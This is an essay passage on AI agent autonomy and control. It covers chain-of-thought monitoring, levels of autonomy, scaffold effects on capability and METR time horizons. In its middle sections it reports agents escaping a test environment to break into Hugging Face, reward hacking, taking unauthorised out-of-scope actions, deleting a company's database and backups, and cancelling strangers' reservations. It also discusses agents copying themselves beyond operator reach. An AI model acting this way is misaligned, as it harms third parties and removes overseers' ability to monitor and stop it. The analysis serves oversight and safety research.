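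A better reply is that in Google's comparison run, where the reasoning was not penalized, it stayed informative, so developers can partly choose to protect readability. Even at the end of the penalized run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Training can also help with the habits themselves. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, is an effective stage at which to influence Gemini's behavior. This fits the older advice to use training for virtues and leave the goals to the scaffold. But companies would have to maintain this restraint even when training on results would give them a more capable agent.

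If a monitor finds a plan to break a rule in an agent's written reasoning, that is a good reason to stop the agent, but finding no such plan is only a weak reason to trust it. Anthropic treats transcripts this way in its 2026 work on misbehaving models, checking them against the alternatives a model had and its behaviour in similar runs. Some of the safeguards Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed also need caution. They suggested acting only when ten copies of a model recommend the same plan, but the copies share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Having a different model check each plan is more independent, provided the plan is complete.

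The record of a model's actions is more reliable than its stated reasoning. A model can change a file or send a message only by requesting it through the scaffold, so a well-built scaffold logs every request, whatever reasons the model gave. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a related argument that because the weights don't change while an agent runs, a long secret plan would need notes, which people can read. This is true of details such as an account number or a half-finished program, but not of the goal itself, because a tendency in the weights is present every time the model runs, even without notes.

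In their calculation, the case for easier detection holds up better than the case for easier direction. If Carlsmith's first two numbers stay the same and only the third is halved, the risk is about 5%, which is half the original estimate and far above 0.05%. Even that figure assumes the operator still has access to the scaffold. If an agent started a copy of itself on someone else's computer, the copy would keep its files and logs there, and the former operator could not read them or edit the goal.

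## The case that people, not agents, decide how much autonomy there is

The first two views disagree about where an agent's goal is kept and whether anyone can read it. A third group of writers focuses on what people decide before any agent runs. Somebody picks its task, connects its tools, chooses which passwords it gets and decides whether anyone will watch. For these writers, "the agent broke away" describes only the last step in a series of human decisions.

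### Five levels, named after the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, states the idea most precisely. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It defines agency separately, as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody checking it has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

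The essay illustrates its five levels with one agent and one request, for a research report on generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and environment stay the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises pages and completes code. | Control everything, since the agent acts only when the user calls on it |
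| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. | Change the agent's work or take over a task at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks which literature to explore further. | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off. | Approve or refuse |
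| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and finds its own way past obstacles. | Read the activity log or use an emergency off-switch |

(The "operator" at level 1 is a user who does most of the work, not an operator in the usual sense.)

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face also define five levels of autonomy, but theirs depend on how much the model's output controls what the program does. *Levels of Autonomy* calls autonomy a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, meaning that on its scale a very capable model can be at level 1, and a weak one at level 5 if its job is simple enough.

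Capability and autonomy are harder to separate in the test the essay proposes for finding an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it falls short, a standby user starts approving or refusing its actions, then gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The help it needed determines its level. An agent built to wait for approval would fail the first round however good its model was, so the result does depend partly on design. But if developers put a better model into an agent that never has to wait, it will need less help and may move up a level, although nobody has decided to make it more autonomous. Capability therefore limits how autonomous an agent can be, and developers choose how much autonomy to give it within that limit.

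The levels don't measure danger either. Some companies' safety rules treat an agent's ability to earn its own money as a warning sign. *Levels of Autonomy* points out that a level 5 agent that can do this alone poses about the same risk as a level 4 agent that can do it after one click of approval.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but remained tools. Later that year, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

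Narayanan and Kapoor describe how people could lose control of AI in two steps. AI becomes more capable, and then more capable AI gains power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, and would work on keeping power away from capable systems. They argue that people who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on this and so concentrate on giving the systems the right goals.

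Narayanan and Kapoor take their methods largely from ordinary engineering. Under the security principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs. Circuit breakers halt a system that passes a safety threshold, and monitoring brings in a person when the system behaves in ways the operator didn't expect. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose out to a less careful rival.

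Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want control, which contradicts the premise that operators will keep granting access because it is profitable. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was careful and leads the industry on safety, whereas Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. They contrast this with social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and market pressure did much less to improve safety. Agents could resemble either case. When a company's agent damages another organisation's systems, the company doesn't automatically bear the cost, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves blame costs that fall on others for past races to cut corners on safety.

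The 2025 essay mentions an agent that escapes and copies itself, but treats this as a form of catastrophic misalignment, which it calls by far the most speculative risk it discusses. In the essay, "speculative" means that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could settle the question. The essay's reason for doubt is that organisations test a system on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. In the essay's example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran anything important.

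The filter works only if failures during the trial stay small. In the summer of 2026, the trials themselves caused problems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control would need no technical breakthroughs, but they now write that controlling agents is not a solved problem and that known methods will fall behind unless companies and governments invest in better ones.

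They have kept the rest of their view. They think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, that an extra dollar does more good when spent on control than on alignment, and that the incidents are primarily a security problem. Earlier in 2026, they and several coauthors had proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). They are also reassured that agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. But that reassurance applies only to the agents people caught, which are poor evidence about any that hid better.

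### "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks"

Two incidents dominated the argument that summer. OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, and agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing acted against real people and projects online. Many headlines called the agents "rogue".

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Mitchell of the Hugging Face paper), objected to the word "rogue" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She saw the incidents as old-fashioned reward hacking by systems that people had built to find software flaws and then placed in flawed or permissive environments. Talk of rogue AI can hide those decisions. Mitchell is more worried about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm.

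Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to the same magazine that people were lumping together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and the UK institute had allowed internet access on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin said. People create agents and give them their tasks, so Martin thinks people have to take responsibility for what the agents do.

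Security technologist Bruce Schneier calls this pattern "genie behavior", in which a model does what someone asks in a way that person didn't expect or want (*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier on Security, 2026). *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) adds two cases from outside the laboratories. In one, an agent doing a routine job for a company ran into a problem and deleted the company's database and all its backups. In the other, an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

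In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it shifts responsibility away from whoever wrote the prompt, often someone who works for an AI company. The UK institute published its exact prompt, and Schneier concluded from it, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. Scientific American, however, reports that in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

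Whether an agent broke a rule or found a loophole matters a lot in deciding how much to blame the prompt, but less in deciding whether the agent was under direction, since in both cases the operator got something nobody had intended. Mitchell's remark has a similar limit, because it explains why the agents hacked but doesn't change the fact that nobody at OpenAI had asked them to hack Hugging Face. Schneier doesn't think the lack of malice makes the problem small, and in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026) he calls hacking by AIs on their own initiative potentially the most destabilizing kind.

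### Whether the system keeps to the design

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, noticed in the same incidents that agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes seemed useful. Because similar behaviour appeared at several developers, he thought it might be hard for any developer to train away. He told Scientific American that AI companies have billions of dollars at stake in getting rid of it, "and they still can't do it." If developers could simply choose how much autonomy agents have, companies with that much at stake should have been able to reduce it.

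Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, seems to disagree about the incentives, arguing in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little reason to impose safety controls unilaterally. But the two arguments concern different safety measures. Companies have good reason to train models to follow instructions, because customers notice when they don't. Nobody outside a company sees how well it monitors a test, and careful monitoring takes time while rivals move ahead. A company could therefore try hard to fix its models and still neglect the environment around them.

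Agreement between developers is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they train their models in broadly similar ways and could all be making the same mistake. The behaviour varied between models, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 taking 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions in the UK test, so choices about training and set-up may still make a large difference. Hobbhahn thinks the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable, but says nobody currently knows how to get rid of it.

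A developer can choose a level of autonomy, but the agent also has to stay at that level. Suppose a company wants a level 4 agent that asks before it spends money. If the scaffold holds every payment until a person clicks "approve", the agent can't use that payment tool alone, whatever the model produces. If the company only writes "ask before you spend" in the prompt, the agent stays at level 4 only if the model follows the instruction. Many real limits are instructions like this, because it is hard to list every consequential action in advance. *Levels of Autonomy* acknowledges this difficulty and asks how a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. As a remedy, it proposes that an outside body test agents and certify the highest level at which each may run. Each certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, and the developer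 would have to renew it if either changed.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit the levels well. The benchmark was meant to run with no people in the loop, as Newport explains in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, so OpenAI had in effect chosen level 5. That can be reasonable, and *Levels of Autonomy* allows for it in a closed environment where an agent's actions can't affect the outside world. The agents stayed at level 5 but left the environment, so the consequences were entirely different even though no user's role had changed.

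A certificate would have lapsed at that moment, but someone would have had to notice. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI's mistake was to assess the model's intent once, at the start of the test. He argues that a long task can create new risks as it proceeds, and that each change should prompt a new decision about which tools the agent may use and whether it should continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

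### Being responsible and being in control

Much of this argument conflates two claims. The first is that people are responsible for what an agent does, so they should answer for it and pay for any damage. The second is that people control the agent, so they can direct it while it runs and stop it when it does something they don't want. Responsibility depends on what people chose and could have foreseen, whereas control depends on what they know and can do at the time.

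People can be responsible for something they don't control. A driver who parks on a hill without setting the handbrake is at fault when the car rolls into a wall, because the driver left it uncontrolled. The programmer Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compares the summer's incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blames the companies for having too few controls. The laboratory in that comparison is to blame for the leak, but it can't call the virus back.

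The first claim is true of OpenAI, which set the task and built the test environment. The second was largely false during the break-in. The agents reached Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). They were still running on OpenAI's hardware, so the company could switch them off, but only if it knew what they were doing. Verma (2026) argues more generally in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has not kept up with what AI can do.

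Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, comes close to treating the two claims as one. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf argues that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident, and that OpenAI benefits from crediting its models with autonomy or intent that they don't have. Khlaaf may be right that the company benefits, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that it could have prevented the break-in. But neither point means that anyone was directing the agents when they entered Hugging Face's systems. The opposite mistake is to excuse the company because the agents acted independently. Kapoor and Narayanan avoid both mistakes. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, but they deny that liability makes the next incident preventable.

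Even the first claim is better supported in ethics than in law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes that would make AI companies responsible for what their systems do, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds gaps in liability, especially for the developers of models. Clearer rules could improve control indirectly, since a company that expects to pay for harm its agents cause has a reason to monitor them. That incentive depends on people still being able to withdraw an agent's access or shut it down. If an agent were paying for its own servers, a court could order its developer to compensate anyone it harmed, but the developer might have no way to stop the agent.

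## How much of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold

Before a company releases a model, it usually tests the model's abilities in one or two scaffolds. Customers then use their own scaffolds, and if the company publishes the weights, anyone can. If scaffolds add little ability, the company's tests are a fair guide to what other people will get. But if a better scaffold adds a lot, a model the company judged safe could work unattended for much longer when someone else runs it, without anybody having decided to allow that.

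Published results seem to conflict badly. In some studies, changing the scaffold doubles an agent's score, while in others it changes the score no more than rerunning the same agent does.

### Why checking can help so much

Suppose an agent needs 300 steps in a row to finish a job, gets each step right 99% of the time, and fails if a single error goes uncorrected. It will finish about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the scaffold checks every step and repairs nine errors in ten, uncorrected errors fall from 1% of steps to 0.1%, and the agent finishes about 74% of the time with the same model (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

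The same calculation suggests why this gain can be hard to find in a better model. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right finishes the job 74% of the time without checks, and checks raise that only to 97%. If the job is ten times as long, checks again raise the success rate from 5% to 74%. So a test of jobs that a model can nearly always finish will show little benefit from a scaffold, even if the scaffold would help a great deal on longer jobs.

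A model that has misunderstood the task may approve its own wrong answer when asked whether it is sure. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models and scaffolds interact, cites evidence that self-correction is unreliable without feedback from outside the model. Running a program's tests is one way to get that feedback.

### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure many kinds of improvement on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of compute *C*, and an addition such as a scaffold raises its score on a test to *p*\*. If training a model to reach *p*\* without the addition would take compute *C*′, the gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the addition raises the score on that test as much as five times the training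 compute would.

They ran no experiments and used results from other papers. Most of the additions they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Their best scaffold figure comes from LATS, which explores a branching tree of attempts, tests them and has the model reflect on the failures. On short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much computing to train, so the gain was above 10, although LATS also used about 80 times as much computing to run. On a set of factual questions, they estimated a gain of about 400 by drawing a line through two data points, and they call that figure very uncertain.

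The measure doesn't work for tasks that need tools, because no amount of extra training can replace the tools, so there is no *C*′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent design with another instead. They also recommended that developers leave a safety buffer by applying protective measures before a model tests as dangerous, because somebody may improve it later. The size of the buffer should depend on how much scaffolds can improve a model.

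Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) made the kind of comparison Davidson and colleagues wanted in their paper *SWE-agent*. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, where an agent succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. On 300 of these problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% through an ordinary Linux command line and 18.0% through an interface the researchers designed for it. The interface had short search commands, showed 100 lines of a file at a time and rejected edits with certain coding errors.

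Some additions made the agent perform worse. It scored 12.0% with a search tool that showed results one by one, as many editors designed for people do, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. The model tended to page through every result until it had used up its budget or its context window.

### METR's comparison of February 2026

By 2026 AI companies were selling scaffolds they had tuned to their own models. METR mostly tests models in two general scaffolds of its own, so sceptics suspected it was understating what agents could do. METR checked by running two models in their makers' scaffolds and measuring each one's time horizon, the length of task it can be expected to finish half the time.

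METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in a plain ReAct loop and GPT-5 in Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one run of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further runs rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the top-rated action. METR next ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Both company scaffolds have much more elaborate prompts, including instructions to keep a to-do list, and Claude Code can also start subagents.

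METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence favoured Triframe, METR's own scaffold. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR checked whether flaws in its tests had hidden an advantage for the company scaffolds. It read transcripts of tasks where these scaffolds did much worse, found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. In case Claude Code needed a larger budget, METR also raised Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed.

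The transcripts offer a partial explanation. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, realised only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People mostly check in on these products as they use them, but nobody does so during METR's tasks. A scaffold can therefore help a programmer who is checking the agent's work without improving what the agent does unattended.

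This is good evidence that METR's figures for these two models aren't badly low, but the bootstrap percentages show only the direction of a difference, not its size, so a modest advantage either way is still possible. METR also thought its set-up of the company scaffolds was rough in places, and that the GPT-5-Codex model might benefit more from Codex than GPT-5 did. It doubted that this would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be sizeable. Less formal trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement either.

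### Other studies that keep the model fixed

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found much larger effects from scaffolding. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a scaffold built for that kind of task with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research papers' results and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench tasks, though it usually cost more to run. On web browsing, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another.

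Agents that fixed one of their own errors during a run were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. This fits the invented example above, although errors may be easier to fix on easier tasks. In the logs from three benchmarks, agents ran into problems with the scaffold or test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard all of one scaffold's results because its prompt contained examples from the test. Comparisons between scaffolds therefore partly measure how well somebody connected each one to the benchmark.

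A year later, Liu and Han (2026) made a more careful comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They pointed out that an agent's score changes from one run to the next, and that hardly anyone had compared the effect of a new scaffold with that of a rerun. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and nothing to manage its history. On the 45 hardest tasks in a checked version of SWE-bench, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same agent also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

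None of the three scaffolds consistently performed best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hard tasks with each of them. On the easier tasks, eight of twelve differences between pairs of scaffolds were within 5 percentage points, which is about the smallest difference that is reliably detectable with a set of 445 tasks.

There were exceptions. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others with one Qwen model, probably because it doesn't ask the model to continue when an answer hits the length limit. But with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. Cost varied more than success did. With one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest and solved about as many tasks.

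Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue instead that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice between leading models. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench tasks, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten the history. The improved scaffold added retries and shortened the history, and the full one also checked every step and could return to an earlier state.

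| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. The scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. That ratio has little general meaning, because the researchers picked models that were close together on a leaderboard and deliberately picked very different scaffolds. Adding a model from two years earlier would have made the model's effect larger than the scaffold's. The gain of 8.5 to 13 points is more useful, and it suggests that checking and recovery help when added to a scaffold that has neither.

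Yet mini-SWE-agent, which is also very simple, kept up with full products in Liu and Han's tests. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhang, Xu and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps. A DeepSeek model in mini-SWE-agent took about 141 steps on Liu and Han's hard tasks, so a tight limit could lower the score of any scaffold that needs many steps to reach the right answer.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

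People designed all the scaffolds so far, but an agent that can program can also edit the program it runs in. In a 2023 essay on scaffolded models, Millidge expected this to be the easiest form of self-improvement.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system that does this by trial and selection (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). It begins with one simple programming agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent reads logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker agents stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score at first sometimes leads to a better design later.

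After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had rewritten themselves to use finer editing tools and to make several attempts at a task, with a model choosing the best. Progress tapered off early when the original agent did all the rewriting, so the later agents seem to have been better at improving agents as well as at the tasks.

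The model weights never changed, and the agents could not alter the tests or the rules for choosing which agent to modify next. Every agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit, and one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one successor, Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit the procedure that produces the improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents compare their failures across several tasks, or compare a failure with another agent's attempt at the same task, before editing themselves.

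| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench sample | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |

These gains are much larger than the few points that separate Claude Code from OpenCode, but most of them start from a very low base. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold also raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5% on 200 SWE-bench tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), another survey, reports that the same model scores 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent. The task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about 34 of the 40 points came from catching up with a simple scaffold that people had already written.

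Hyperagents gives a starker example, in which the first agent scored zero at predicting which research papers a conference would accept because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The best later agents reached a median of 71%, compared with 63% for a reviewing agent designed by people. The researchers say that part of the early gain came from learning the format, and that they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement. But they found that improvement procedures learned on some tasks also helped with the unrelated task of grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems, where the original procedure had produced no improvement.

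The Mendel Gödel Machine's result is harder to dismiss. Its model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is small and freely available, and its starting score of 50.8% shows that the initial scaffold already worked. Changes to the scaffold alone took it past the published score of GPT-5, a far larger model. However, Polyglot exercises are short and self-contained, and the agents improved by studying their failures on benchmark tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work. The evolved scaffold's advantage looks smaller on SWE-bench. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the evolved agent scored 78.3% on 60 tasks, while the same model scored 67% to 72% in ready-made scaffolds on Liu and Han's easier tasks. With only 60 tasks, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

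### Why the results differ

The biggest reason for the disagreement is the quality of the weaker scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which five scaffolds around one model were 27.4 points apart. One of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A bad scaffold, or a good one connected badly, can hide most of what a model can do. Once a scaffold works properly, further engineering usually adds much less.

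Newer models also seem to depend less on their scaffolds, at least in programming. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that GPT-4o's SWE-bench score ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5's scores in Liu and Han's three scaffolds differed by at most about 2 points on the larger task set. Over the same period, better models greatly improved scores in an unchanged scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5.

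But a new model can still be sensitive to its scaffold. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style jobs in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92.3% of the time in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. GLM-5.1's success rate stayed within a point across all four scaffolds, yet it gained 13 points in the grid of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, more than either of the other models. Sensitivity to scaffolds therefore can't be a fixed property of a model.

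The kind of task matters too, although the pattern is less clear. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, in which scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 28 points. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave three leading models 36 long tasks in AI research, and changing the scaffold moved no model's best-of-three score by more than 0.035. Average scores moved somewhat more, which suggests that the scaffold affected how consistently the models did well, not the best they could do. Programming may show small differences partly because a command line already suits it very well and developers train their models heavily to use one.

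A model may do badly in a new scaffold only because it has not been trained in it, which complicates all these comparisons. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026) distinguishes how good a scaffold could be from how well a given model uses it. On small web tasks, some new scaffolds did worse than the old one at first, but after the model was trained further in them, every one with greater potential did better. Tests with a fixed model can therefore underestimate what someone with access to the weights could achieve.

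Testing a model in a poor scaffold is the most avoidable mistake a developer can make when deciding how large a safety buffer to leave. Good scaffolds are free, so anyone could spend an afternoon setting one up and get the ability that the test missed. If the model was tested in a good scaffold, the programming evidence suggests a smaller buffer, perhaps 5 to 15 points on tasks of a few hours. I trust that range much less for other kinds of work or for jobs lasting weeks, and none of these studies covers the large teams of agents that companies began to run in 2026.

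Scaffolds can also change whether an agent follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking tasks with rules of conduct. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the scaffold had a reviewer check its work, and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy itself. It ranked first of the four models in the first scaffold and last in the second. The change of scaffold had no significant effect on another model. The sample was too small to establish that models differ in this way, but a good safety result in one scaffold is weak evidence of safety in another.

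### An experiment that would settle it

Davidson and colleagues proposed controlled experiments within a single family of models, and later work makes it fairly clear how to design a good one. The experiment would test three or more generations of models from one developer, running each in a plain loop, in two well-made products, and in a scaffold that a self-modifying system had tuned on separate tasks. The test tasks would be new and varied, and would take a skilled person from an hour to several weeks. The agents would get no human help. Every combination of model and scaffold would have the same budget and be rerun several times.

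The hard part is finding enough long tasks. Liu and Han needed 445 tasks to detect a difference of 5 points reliably. If outcomes were about as noisy, a little over 100 would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points, but that is still a lot of tasks that take weeks. At least one of the model families should have open weights, so that the researchers could repeat the comparison after training the models in each scaffold.

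The key comparison is between an older model in the tuned scaffold and its successor in the plain loop. If the older model does as well, and the tuned scaffold's advantage over the plain loop grows with task length, a developer's buffer should cover at least one whole generation of progress. If that advantage shrinks with each new generation even on the longest tasks, testing a model in a simple, well-made scaffold is enough to show roughly what it could do, whoever uses it.

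## How much work agents can do without human help

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work agents can do unattended. Its main figure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that an agent is expected to finish half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated as new models are tested, explains the calculation. The shortage of long test tasks, which makes scaffolds hard to compare, also limits this measure.

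### Timing people, then agents

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts as the length of the task, which stops one very slow attempt from dominating the average. If it has no successful attempts at a task, a researcher estimates the length. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly from those three fields, which range in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

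An agent then attempts each task several times, usually between six and eight, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for passes that came from reward hacking and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task of length *t*, and *h* and β are the values that best fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

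Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an invented slope of 0.6. For *p* to be 0.8, the exponential term has to equal 1/4, so log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* = ln 4 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31. The 80% time horizon is therefore 16 / 2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours. The same curve gives the agent a 92% chance on a one-hour task and 12% on a month's work of 160 hours. For a 99% chance, the task would have to be about five minutes long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because doing so would require many more short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. But an operator who wants to leave an agent alone with something important needs that kind of reliability, and the headline figure of 16 hours is a poor guide to it.

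The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might take only a few hours to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours.

A 50% success rate can combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who learns which tasks an agent reliably completes can leave it alone with those and check its work on the others.

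### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives these estimates:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

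Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, and since 2024 about every 89 days. These rates depend on which tasks METR includes. When it enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper.

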